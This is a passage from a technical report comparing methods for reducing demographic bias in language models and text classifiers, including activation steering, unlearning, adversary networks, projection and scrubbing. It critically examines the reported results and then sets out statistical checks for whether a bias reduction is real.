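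No published study appears to have tested FGM or PGD debiasing on a current frontier model. It is also unclear whether safety training of this kind changes demographic bias as a side effect. Running a bias benchmark before and after the training would test this with little compute.

### Fairness Mediator

The nearest thing to PGD debiasing in a large chat model is the method that Xiao, Liu and colleagues describe in *Fairness Mediator*. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, while it processes a query. The preparation and the adjustment go as follows:

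1. ChatGPT lists 100 stereotyped concepts for an attribute such as religion and writes ten sentences about each, such as "The violence was carried out by a Muslim". The researchers review the sentences and cut off the group's name.
2. The chat model reads each unfinished sentence. The researchers record its activations at the last token and the probability it gives each group as the next word. They take the activations from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that seem to store factual associations.
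3. For each layer, they train a probe, a small network that predicts the group probabilities from the activations.
4. They select the layers whose probes predict best, nine out of 32 in the smaller models.
5. When a query arrives, PGD-style steps shift the activations $m$ in those layers until the probe $f$ predicts nearly equal probabilities.

Each step is

$$m \leftarrow \Pi\big(m - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_m D_{\text{KL}}(f(m) \,\|\, U))\big)$$

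where $U$ gives every group the same probability and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probe's prediction is from $U$. The projection $\Pi$ keeps each coordinate within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The process stops after 20 steps, or earlier if $D_{\text{KL}}$ falls below 0.03. With two groups, 0.03 corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38%, so "neutral" is approximate.

Adversarial training uses the perturbation to change the model's weights, whereas this method uses the perturbation itself as the correction. The stereotype therefore stays in the weights and returns when the correction is switched off. The method is closer to that of Iskander and colleagues, who also used a classifier's gradient to move the embeddings of an already trained encoder.

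### What the correction achieved

The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Each offers two social groups and "unknown" as answers. In a clear context the text contains the answer, and in an ambiguous one "unknown" is correct. If $n$ is the number of answers that name a group and $n_b$ the number of those that fit the stereotype, the bias scores are

$$s_{\text{clear}} = \frac{2n_b}{n} - 1, \qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2n_b}{n} - 1\right)$$

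Zero is neutral, and a negative score means that the answers go against the stereotype. These are results in percent for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model from Meta:

| | Clear context, before → after | Ambiguous context, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.52 → 0.35 | 11.86 → 0.07 |
| Physical appearance | 13.72 → 0.85 | 4.79 → −1.75 |
| Religion | 10.14 → −1.19 | 9.68 → −1.29 |
| Socioeconomic status | 10.43 → 0.75 | 7.57 → −0.48 |
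| Gender | 1.89 → −0.25 | 0.78 → −0.19 |
| Race | 0.70 → 0.39 | 0.07 → 0.00 |

Across all nine attributes, the magnitude of the bias score fell by an average of 84% in clear contexts and 80% in ambiguous ones. The best competing method was counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which fine-tunes the model on text with the demographic words swapped. Its reductions were 21 and 38 percentage points smaller, respectively. On LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, tested on three attributes, the reductions were 66% in clear contexts and 86% in ambiguous ones. Random perturbations left the scores for age and religion almost unchanged, so the gradient's direction matters.

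These bias scores are less impressive given the model's accuracy. In the tests of different settings, the corrected 7B model answered 37.5% of the age questions and 32.6% of the religion questions correctly. Guessing among three options would give 33.3% accuracy and a bias score of about zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls this kind of result "vacuous neutrality". The correction lowered accuracy by only 3.63% on average, so the model was probably close to guessing beforehand too.

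The way $\epsilon$ was chosen also inflates the reported improvement. Xiao and colleagues tested values between three and nine standard deviations of the layer's activations, and picked one for each attribute using 10% of the benchmark's own questions. For religion in clear contexts, the seven values of $\epsilon$ gave scores from −1.19 to 6.71 with no clear trend. The average absolute score was 3.2, which is 69% lower than the original 10.14, whereas the chosen $\epsilon$ gave a reduction of 88%.

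In a test with free-text answers, the share of biased answers about age fell from 7.06% to 1.45%. Just adding a debiasing instruction to the prompt lowered it to 1.49%. The original model was rarely biased on the other attributes because it often refused to answer.

### Effect on ability and running cost

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and the scores with and without the correction matched to two decimal places in every subject area. They attribute this to early stopping, since a neutral question needs no correction. But the algorithm in their paper adds random noise to the activations before it checks whether to stop, and noise should change at least a few answers. Their code probably skips the noise when no correction is needed. If so, the MMLU result shows that the correction switches off on neutral questions, but not how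 it affects ability when it is active.

For the 13B model, preparing the probes took 2.3 minutes per attribute, compared with 908 minutes for CDA. Each query took 0.152 seconds with the correction and 0.050 seconds without it, about three times as long. CDA took 0.175 seconds, but only because the researchers kept its added LoRA matrices separate from the model, and merging them into the weights would remove that delay. These timings are for multiple-choice questions. The correction would add more time to a long written answer if its steps had to run for every new token.

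Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MASCRDM*, got much weaker results when they used Fairness Mediator as a comparison for their own method:

| | Bias, clear context | Bias, ambiguous context | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.02 → 1.43 | 3.99 → 3.41 | 61.4 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.79 → 3.37 | 3.97 → 2.26 | 47.1 → 45.8 |

Bias in ambiguous contexts fell by 15% and 43% in the two models, while bias in clear contexts rose in both. Part of the difference may be because Zhang and colleagues started from base models, whereas Xiao and colleagues used chat models in their main tests. Qwen3-8B scored well above chance on BBQ, so it is a more informative test than the 7B model.

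### Comparing answers without gradients

In *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025) use only the model's answers, so their method would also work through a commercial interface. They gave descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data to Llama 3 8B and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They created eight versions of each description by varying sex (male or female), race (African-American or Caucasian) and charge degree (misdemeanor or felony). If fewer than 90% of the answers match the original, the method reverses the original answer.

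One disagreement among eight lowers the match to 87.5%, so the method keeps an answer only if all eight agree. Two defendants who differ only in race share the same eight versions. If the model answers "yes" for one and "no" for the other, the method reverses both answers, so the two still get different predictions. Such reversals can offset a gap between group averages, but they don't make the model treat similar people alike. Charge degree isn't a demographic trait, and it may be legitimate evidence.

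The abstract reports an improvement of up to 27 percentage points. That figure is the best result on any single prompt. Gregio and colleagues used eight prompts with different examples, some of them deliberately biased. The averages below are calculated from their results for each prompt:

| Gap between racial groups (points) | Average before → after | Largest drop on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 23.5 → 9.1 | 27 |
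| False positive rate | 19.6 → 5.8 | 21 |
| Share predicted to reoffend | 25.1 → 8.6 | 27 |
| Precision | 9.6 → 17.4 | none |

The first three gaps fell by an average of 14 to 17 points, which is still large. But the gap in precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are correct, grew on all eight prompts. On the prompt that told the model to be unbiased, the true positive gap started at only 12 points, and the method raised it to 15. Overall accuracy stayed near 66%, which implies that about half of the reversed answers had been right. Gregio and colleagues call the computation required negligible, but eight queries per decision take roughly eight times as much computation as one.

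### Unlearning a stereotype

Unlearning changes the weights to weaken something that a model has learned. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, applied it to questions about money that can be answered with "women" or "men". Their loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1 L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{learn}} + \lambda_3 (p_s - p_a)^2 + \lambda_4 L_{\text{norm}}$$

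where $p_s$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its opposite. The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other one more likely. The third penalises any difference between them, and the last keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts.

The third term does not need the missing label, because its target is a balance between two answers. Without this term, Gemma-2 went from choosing the stereotyped answer 81% of the time to choosing the opposite one 100% of the time. The method includes no worst-case perturbation, but PGD could add one by searching for the embedding shift that most widens the difference between the two answers.

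Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make decisions from personal records and measured equalized odds between men and women. Lower is better in every column:

| | Gap between the two answers | Income | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
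| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Unlearning reduced the gap between the answers by 85% to 93%, but the unfairness of later decisions about income and employment fell by only 4% to 11%. The credit results varied much more, probably because that dataset is small, and Llama's score got worse. Accuracy hardly changed on income and employment.

Eight of the nine equalized-odds scores improved, which is statistically significant in a sign test ($p = 0.019$). But a sign test uses only the direction of each change, and the nine comparisons reuse the same three models and three datasets. The evidence that unlearning helps later decisions is fairly consistent, but the effect is small and the evidence covers only binary gender.

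## Choosing between gradient perturbations and other debiasing methods

FGM and PGD require access to gradients and at least some trainable weights. A developer with both could also train an adversary network, rewrite the training text or balance the training data. Someone who can only read a model's embeddings can project demographic information out of them, and someone who sees only its answers can still delete gendered words from the input. Several of these alternatives require less computation than gradient perturbations, and some have better evidence.

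### Removing words and balancing the data

Scrubbing deletes first names, pronouns and words such as "husband" and "Mrs" before the model reads the text. On the biographies, Prost and colleagues found that it lowered the average TPR gap from 0.091 to 0.070 and accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%. Their own method, which removes the gender component from every word's embedding, reached almost the same gap with 81.7% accuracy. They attribute its higher accuracy to keeping the other information in gendered words, which scrubbing deletes.

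Scrubbing leaves proxies in the text, and it doesn't remove signs of group membership in how people write, such as the dialect of the tweets.

Balancing drops or repeats training examples until each gender is equally common within each label, as *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) defines it. It needs gender labels but no change to the model. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) compares several methods on the balanced version of BIOS-2, a dataset of biographies, with a fairness score for which higher is better:

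| | Fairness score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Balanced training (two versions) | 95.9 and 96.4 | 92.6 and 92.9 |
| Adversary network | 97.8 | 91.9 |
| INLP | 91.8 | 91.9 |

Balancing achieved about four fifths of the adversary network's improvement without losing accuracy.

### Adversary networks and gradient reversal

Most adversary networks receive the embedding through a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. A single update therefore trains the adversary to predict the protected attribute and trains the encoder to make that prediction harder.

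Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output and showed that its inputs determine which fairness measure the training targets. An adversary that sees only the prediction targets demographic parity. Adding the true answer makes the target equalized odds, and training the adversary only on examples with one true answer makes it equal opportunity. FGM and PGD have no comparable setting. The main model's weights $W$ move against

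$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\nabla_W L_A$$

where $L_P$ is the task loss, $L_A$ is the adversary's loss and $\alpha$ is a weight. The middle term removes the part of the task update that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task does not help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss.

On the census income data, this reduced the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women from 8.2 to 1.1 percentage points and the gap in false positive rate from 6.7 to 0.5. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The TPR gap narrowed almost entirely because the model correctly identified fewer high-earning men (56.5%, down from 63.3%), while the rate for women stayed at about 55%.

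Zhang and colleagues call the training "hard to get right and often touchy", because badly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. They had to increase $\alpha$ and shrink the step size during training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a much worse result for adversarial debiasing on the same census data, with an equalized-odds gap of 14.2 points that varied by 8.6 between runs. A direct penalty on the dependence between prediction and gender left a gap of 2.4 points and gave higher accuracy. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but with remaining gaps of about 1 point in one and 14 in the other, the method's results depend heavily on who tunes it.

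Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured the instability on the dialectal tweets at a ratio of 0.8. They ran each method with ten random seeds. An ensemble of adversaries often learns the same thing several times over, so they also tried a penalty that forces its members to use different features. The ± figures are standard deviations:

| | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) | Race predicted from the embedding (%) |
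|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6 |
| INLP | 68.5 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 66.6 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3 |
| Ensemble with difference penalty | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5 |

With one adversary, gaps of 9 and 17 points would both be ordinary outcomes, so a single run is a poor estimate of the gap. The penalty halved this variation and gave the smallest gap. Giving the adversary too much weight made the model more biased again.

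The last column shows that hiding an attribute and making fairer decisions are different goals. The adversaries more than halved the TPR gap but left race almost as easy to predict from the embedding as before, while INLP hid race much better and reduced the gap less. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in an experiment on detecting smiles in photographs. Adding random noise to a part of the network that carries gender information cut an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 98.9% to 54.2%, but the demographic parity gap went from 14.1 to 14.8 points. Penalizing the gap directly lowered it to 8.6 points and left the attacker's accuracy at 98.9%. Someone who wants fairer decisions therefore shouldn't choose a method by how well it hides the attribute.

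### Projection and concept erasure

In each round, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, removes the component of every embedding that lies along the weight vector $w$ of a linear attribute classifier:

$$e' = e - \frac{w \cdot e}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

In the earlier example, with $e = (0.6, 0.1)$ and $w = (3, -4)$, the projection gives (0.432, 0.324), and the classifier's score becomes zero. The rounds continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The encoder stays fixed, and only the task model's last layer needs retraining. Iskander and colleagues take the same step with a nonlinear classifier, using the gradient of its score, which for a linear classifier is $w$. Unlike an FGM perturbation, the projection also applies to new texts when the model is in use.

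After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. That many rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the similarities between other words less.

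Nonlinear erasure aims to defeat neural networks too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection after which the embeddings of the two groups have nearly the same distribution. Their measure of the difference, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions survive. These are results for biographies with embeddings from a frozen BERT:

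| Dimensions kept | Occupation accuracy (%) | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 79.5 | 0.156 |
| 350 | 72.7 | 0.104 |
| 250 | 70.1 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 0.066 |

With 50 dimensions, a neural network could predict gender barely better than chance, but the model had also lost 25 points of accuracy. Many words that indicate gender also indicate occupation, and the projection is not tailored to the task that follows. Iskander and colleagues started from nearly the same accuracy and TPR gap with frozen BERT and reached a gap of 0.099 while losing only 1.1 points of accuracy. The comparison is loose because the data splits and classifiers differ, but it suggests that complete erasure removes far more information than is necessary to reduce the TPR gap. Complete erasure makes more sense when the embeddings themselves have to be safe to share.

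Erasure lowered accuracy less on the tweets. Keeping 50 dimensions reduced the gap from 0.150 to 0.069 and accuracy from 75.8% to 71.8%. Two older nonlinear methods reached similar gaps with 73.9% accuracy.

### Training on rewritten text

An alternative to perturbing embeddings is to rewrite the text itself and train on the result with the original label. For example, "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 passages this way, then trained a language model on them to automate the rewriting. This model changes gender, race or age, and adjusts the names and pronouns that refer to the same person. Its rewrites were closer to human ones than those of two rule-based tools.

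They measured the share of predictions that change when the rewriting model alters the input, so lower is better. For RoBERTa, fine-tuning on rewritten text reduced this share from 4.66% to 3.23% on average over five tasks. Accuracy barely changed, with the average score on six tasks falling from 84.3 to 83.9. They also pre-trained a model from scratch on 160 gigabytes of partly rewritten text, using 256 graphics cards. After fine-tuning on rewritten text, this model's share was 3.19%, only 0.04 percentage points lower than with rewritten fine-tuning alone, which takes far less compute.

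The same rewriting model produced the training data and the test, which favours the method. Tests from other sources gave mixed results for the pre-trained model. The share of word-association tests with a significant bias fell from 60% to 37%, but the model's preference for racially stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs rose from 53.9% to 57.6%, where 50% is neutral.

Rewriting can change the demographic group of the people a text mentions, but not the author's dialect. It can also make the text false, as when Queen Victoria becomes "King Victor". Counterfactual logit pairing relies on similar swaps, so it has some of the same limits.

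### Scrubbing against gradient reversal in recruitment

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) is the most direct test of whether adversarial methods can replace scrubbing. It uses FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs with short biographies. Each CV has two suitability scores, one with added gender bias and one without. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained on the biased scores, as a company with a biased hiring history would have to, and kept the unbiased ones for evaluation.

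The comparison covered nine embedding models. Two assign each word a fixed vector (fastText and GloVe), three are general language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet), two are designed for whole sentences (all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2), and two are commercial models from OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large). The embeddings stayed fixed, and a small network combined them with structured information such as education and experience. Gradient reversal is therefore also possible with a closed embedding model, because the reversed gradient only has to reach the small network.

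A classifier could predict gender from the original biographies and CV data 96.9% to 99.5% of the time. After scrubbing, accuracy fell to between 74.5% and 80.2%, with OpenAI's larger model revealing the most. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then trained the scoring network with and without gradient reversal on both versions of the text. The figures below are averages over the nine embedding models, calculated from their individual results. "Found" means that a person in the unbiased top 100 also appears in the model's top 100:

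| | Difference between men's and women's scores (KL divergence) | Smaller group ÷ larger group in the top 100 | Qualified men found (%) | Qualified women found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.227 | 0.28 | 93.4 | 39.7 |
| Original text, gradient reversal | 0.092 | 0.55 | 91.4 | 60.8 |
| Scrubbed text | 0.022 | 0.75 | 81.6 | 66.0 |
| Scrubbed text, gradient reversal | 0.024 | 0.76 | 87.8 | 69.1 |

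A ratio of 0.28 means about 22 people from one gender and 78 from the other. On the original text, gradient reversal improved both the ratio and the score difference for all nine models, and reduced the gap between qualified men and women found from about 54 points to 31. Scrubbing alone reduced that gap to 16 points. It beat gradient reversal on the original text for all nine models on the ratio and score difference, and for eight of the nine on the gap.

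Scrubbing has a smaller gap partly because it finds fewer qualified men. Averaged across the two genders, gradient reversal on the original text found a slightly higher share of qualified people (76%) than scrubbing did (74%).

Adding gradient reversal after scrubbing narrowed the gap in people found for five models and widened it for four. The percentages imply that the unbiased top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes a result by about two points. The small differences in the last two rows could therefore easily be noise. However, gradient reversal raised the average share found for eight of the nine models, which may be a reason to use both methods.

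Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements scrubbing and does not replace it. *What's in a Name?* (2019), which describes an earlier method for the real biographies, reports results consistent with this. Its improvements are smaller once names and pronouns are removed, probably because most of the gender information is removed with them. However, the recruitment study uses synthetic data, covers only binary gender, and did not test FGM or PGD, so it is unknown how much of their benefit would remain after scrubbing.

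### Working without demographic labels

*MABR* (AAAI 2025) adds a small classifier to each layer of the encoder to predict, without seeing the label, whether the main model will answer correctly. The method treats a confident prediction as a sign that the text contains a simple shortcut, and flags the text. It also flags texts that the main model gets wrong. A second classifier on each layer learns to distinguish flagged from unflagged texts, and its reversed gradient trains the encoder to remove the difference.

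The researchers tested it with BERT against four other methods, on the same data and over five runs. INLP and R-LACE, another linear projection, use demographic labels. JTT gives extra weight to texts that a first model got wrong, and BLIND gives less weight to texts that an auxiliary model flags:

| | Tweets: accuracy (%) / TPR gap | Biographies: accuracy (%) / TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.1 / 0.243 | 86.9 / 0.135 |
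| INLP | 75.3 / 0.198 | 85.7 / 0.131 |
| R-LACE | 73.9 / 0.140 | 86.8 / 0.133 |
| JTT | 76.2 / 0.191 | 84.9 / 0.132 |
| BLIND | 75.9 / 0.202 | 82.6 / 0.136 |
| *MABR* | 76.6 / 0.137 | 85.7 / 0.101 |

*MABR* had the smallest gap on both datasets and lost 0.5 and 1.2 points of accuracy. Using several layers mattered most on the biographies, where the gap was 0.128 without them. The results don't include the variation between runs. The method also treats ease of classification as a sign of bias, which is questionable because a text may be easy to classify when the evidence in it is clear and legitimate. Still, it has been tested more broadly on classifiers than label-free FGM or PGD.

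### An adversary network against FGSM in hospitals

Only one of these studies directly compares an adversary network with gradient perturbations, and it uses medical records instead of text. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) predicts COVID-19 test results from blood tests and vital signs. One model was trained with gradient reversal against three adversaries, which predicted age, gender and ethnicity. Another used FGSM to perturb a hidden layer using the gradient of the task loss, with no demographic labels. Both started from the same simple network.

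They trained on patients from Oxford and also tested the models on three other hospital groups. The figures are AUC, for which higher is better:

| | Oxford | Birmingham | Bedford | Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.857 |
| Three adversaries | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| FGSM | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.812 | 0.817 |

At Oxford, the two methods reduced performance by about the same amount. At Bedford and Portsmouth, performance fell by four to five points with FGSM and by one point or less with the adversaries, even though the abstract states that adversarial learning did not affect generalisation.

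Rohanian and colleagues then checked whether an attacker could recover demographic traits from the hidden layer. For age, the attacker's AUC fell from 0.813 with ordinary training to 0.574 with the adversaries and 0.472 with FGSM, where 0.5 is chance. But they trained the attacker only on the ordinary model's hidden layer. Two networks can encode the same information in different coordinates, so an attacker trained on one may fail on the other even if no information has been removed. Retraining the attacker on each model would show whether it can still recover the traits.

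The study provides evidence about accuracy and weaker evidence about privacy. It does not show which method makes predictions fairer, because it did not compare error rates between demographic groups for the three models.

### Which method to try first

If the bias comes from explicit words that the task does not need, scrubbing them is the easiest first step, and rewriting the fine-tuning data is the next if deletion hurts accuracy. FGM or PGD is then worth the extra computation only if it improves on that baseline. If dialect or style reveals the group, editing individual words will not remove the signal. When demographic labels are available, balancing the training data is the simplest option, and both adversary networks and attribute perturbations have reduced large gaps on the tweets. Without repeated runs of the attribute perturbation, we can't tell whether it trains more stably than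 an adversary network.

If the encoder is frozen, the natural choices are projection or SenSR on a small network above the embeddings. If a regulator or client requires a particular group fairness measure, a direct penalty on that measure or an adversary with inputs suited to it is a better fit than FGM or PGD.

Scores from different studies, including those in the accuracy column below, cannot be used to rank these methods. On tweets with the same 0.8 imbalance, INLP reached 62% accuracy and a gap of 0.16 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but 68.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.25 in Han and colleagues' comparison. Studies use different encoders, data splits and ways of computing the gap, and these choices alone can change scores as much as a change of method.

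| Method | Attribute labels needed? | Model access needed? | Cost to run | Change in accuracy | Fairness measure targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM or PGD against the task loss | No | Gradients and trainable weights | 2 passes per batch for FGM, K + 1 for PGD | Summaries: ROUGE-1 down 5–8% | None directly |
| FGM against an attribute classifier | Yes, at least to train that classifier | Gradients and a trainable encoder | An extra classifier and an extra pass | Tweets: −3 to +2 points | None directly |
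| SenSR | No, but needs names, word pairs or some labels | Embeddings | Many gradient steps per batch | Text tasks: 0 to −1.3 points | Individual fairness |
| Adversary network | Yes | Embeddings and trainable layers above them | A second network and careful tuning | Census: −1.5 points; tweets: +2.7 | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity, depending on its inputs |
| INLP | Yes | Embeddings | Low; a series of linear classifiers | Tweets: −3.1 points | None directly; hides the attribute from linear classifiers |
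| Nonlinear erasure | Yes | Embeddings | Moderate; one learned projection | Biographies: −7 to −26 points | None directly; hides the attribute from neural networks |
| *MABR* | No | Trainable encoder | Two extra classifiers per layer | −0.5 to −1.6 points | None directly |
| Balanced training data | Yes | Trainable weights | Very low | Biographies: +0.2 to +0.5 points | Equal opportunity, approximately |
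| Rewritten training text | No, but needs a list of demographic words | Trainable weights | One rewriting pass; very high if it includes pre-training | RoBERTa: −0.4 points | Counterfactual consistency |
| Scrubbing | No, but needs a word list | None | Very low, but applies to every new text | Biographies: −1.4 points | None directly; removes explicit cues |

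## How to test whether the bias has fallen

A smaller TPR gap after adversarial training does not by itself show that a model relies less on gender or race. The model may have become worse at its task, the test set may be too small, or any extra training might have had the same effect. The steps below check for these and other problems.

### Compare models at equal task quality

A classifier that never answers "surgeon" has a TPR gap of zero for surgeons, because it correctly identifies none of either gender. Han and colleagues list a random classifier alongside their debiased models for the tweets. Its accuracy is 50% and its gap is zero, which is smaller than the gap of any debiased model. AdvSumm's best framing score was also at the setting where its summaries had collapsed.

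To compare methods at equal accuracy, one can train the model at several perturbation sizes and plot accuracy against the gap for each. Suppose one method reaches 75% accuracy with a gap of 0.12 at a small $\epsilon$, and 72% with a gap of 0.07 at a larger one. A rival with 72% accuracy and a gap of 0.09 looks fairer than the first point, but it is less fair than the second, which has the same accuracy. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) warn that studies use inconsistent rules to choose which model to report, and propose comparing the area under each method's whole curve instead.

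Single scores that combine accuracy and fairness are a poor substitute for reporting the two separately. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance from a perfect model, $\sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2 + \text{gap}^2}$, with both in percentage points. Its undebiased model for the tweets scores 47.7, only slightly better than the 50 that a coin flip would score.

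The plot should also show each group's true positive rate, because a gap can close when the better-served group's rate falls. The final perturbation size should be chosen on validation data, since the best of ten sizes on the test set may have scored well by chance. Arzaghi and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy alone and measured fairness afterwards, so they did not pick a model for its fairness score. However, they used test accuracy, which makes their accuracy figures slightly too favourable.

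### Add random noise and ordinary fine-tuning as controls

Training on perturbed embeddings makes a model less likely to overfit, which may shrink the gap between demographic groups even when the perturbations don't follow the gradient. A control model trained with random perturbations shows how much of the reduction comes from this effect. The random perturbations must go into the same layer as the adversarial ones and have the same overall norm.

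Targeted methods also need a more closely matched control. For a perturbation against an attribute classifier, the control can be the same method with the classifier trained on shuffled gender labels. For SenSR, it can be a random subspace with as many dimensions as the sensitive one. If the control reduces bias as much as the method does, the improvement did not come from targeting the demographic direction.

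The other control is ordinary fine-tuning of the same network, from the same starting weights and for the same number of updates. It identifies gains that come from a better encoder or longer training. Wang and colleagues' biography results lack this control, so the source of their accuracy gain with FastText is unclear.

### Repeat the training and put an interval on the gap

A true positive rate measured on a limited number of texts is uncertain. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of true class members in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

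$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With rates of about 0.8 and 100 people per group, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0016} \approx 0.057$, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. With rates of 0.75 and 2,000 people per group, the margin is about ±0.03. This is similar to the test by Shen and colleagues, who used 8,000 tweets divided equally among four combinations of sentiment and dialect. At a rate of 0.8, a margin of ±0.05 requires about 500 people per group.

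The width of the interval around a TPR gap depends on the number of surgeons tested, not the total number of people. The invented test near the start of this report had 500 men and 500 women, but only 100 of the men and 20 of the women were surgeons. Its TPR gap of −0.20 therefore has an interval of about ±0.23, which includes zero.

A change in the gap between groups is harder to measure than the gap itself. With 100 people per group, the change between two models tested on separate texts would be uncertain by about ±0.16. Testing both models on the same texts usually reduces this uncertainty, because the models tend to get the same difficult texts wrong. The confidence interval for the change should then come from resampling the texts and recomputing the change each time.

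None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. Han and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.8 points for a single adversary network. With that much variation, the interval for the average gap would be ±9.5 points with three runs and ±2.7 points with ten.

### Correct the root mean square gap for noise

The root mean square gap has a further problem, which is that it is above zero even for a perfectly fair model. Random errors make some measured gaps positive and others negative, and squaring makes them all positive. If $s_y$ is the standard error of the gap for class $y$, then on average

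$$\text{measured Gap}_y^2 \approx \text{true Gap}_y^2 + s_y^2$$

If a test set has 28 occupations, with 100 men and 100 women in each, and the true positive rate is 0.8 for everyone, sampling noise alone would produce a root mean square gap of about 0.057. Subtracting the average sampling variance $s_y^2$ (0.0032 here) before taking the root corrects for this. A measured gap of 0.09 becomes $\sqrt{0.0081 - 0.0032} = 0.07$, and a measured gap of 0.07 becomes 0.04. Noise can therefore also hide progress, since the measured gap falls by only 22% when the real reduction is about 41%.

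Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the same correction for the variance of a model's performance across many groups. They also show that ordinary bootstrapping gives unreliable intervals for this variance, because drawing new test sets at random from the existing one adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even when each resample received the usual correction. Subtracting roughly twice the sampling variance from each resample's estimate raised the share of intervals containing zero to over 99%.

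Correcting the intervals can change the conclusion. For a model trained on the census income data, the uncorrected intervals implied definite differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the possibility of no difference could no longer be ruled out.

### Test on names, groups and intersections that training did not use

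A method can learn to treat a specific list of names alike, as SenSR did when its subspace came from the test names. Evaluators therefore have to split the list of names and identity terms before training and report results separately for each part. Evaluating the method on different topics is a stronger test. Arzaghi and colleagues trained their unlearning method only on questions about money, then tested it on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which cover other subjects and include names and pronouns absent from training. Gender bias fell on both benchmarks.

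Combinations of traits, such as race and gender, need their own test because gaps between subgroups can cancel out in the averages. Suppose a model recognises 90% of white men and black women but 70% of black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. The rate is then 80% for men, women, white people and black people, so testing by gender alone or by race alone shows no gap.

Groups defined by more than one attribute are often very small. Lum and colleagues note that some combinations of race and gender in the census data contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. Even with 50 class members in each group, the gap between two groups with rates near 0.8 is uncertain by ±0.16. Leaving small groups out of the analysis hides how the model treats them, so it is better to collect or write more test texts.

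### Train a fresh classifier to recover the attribute

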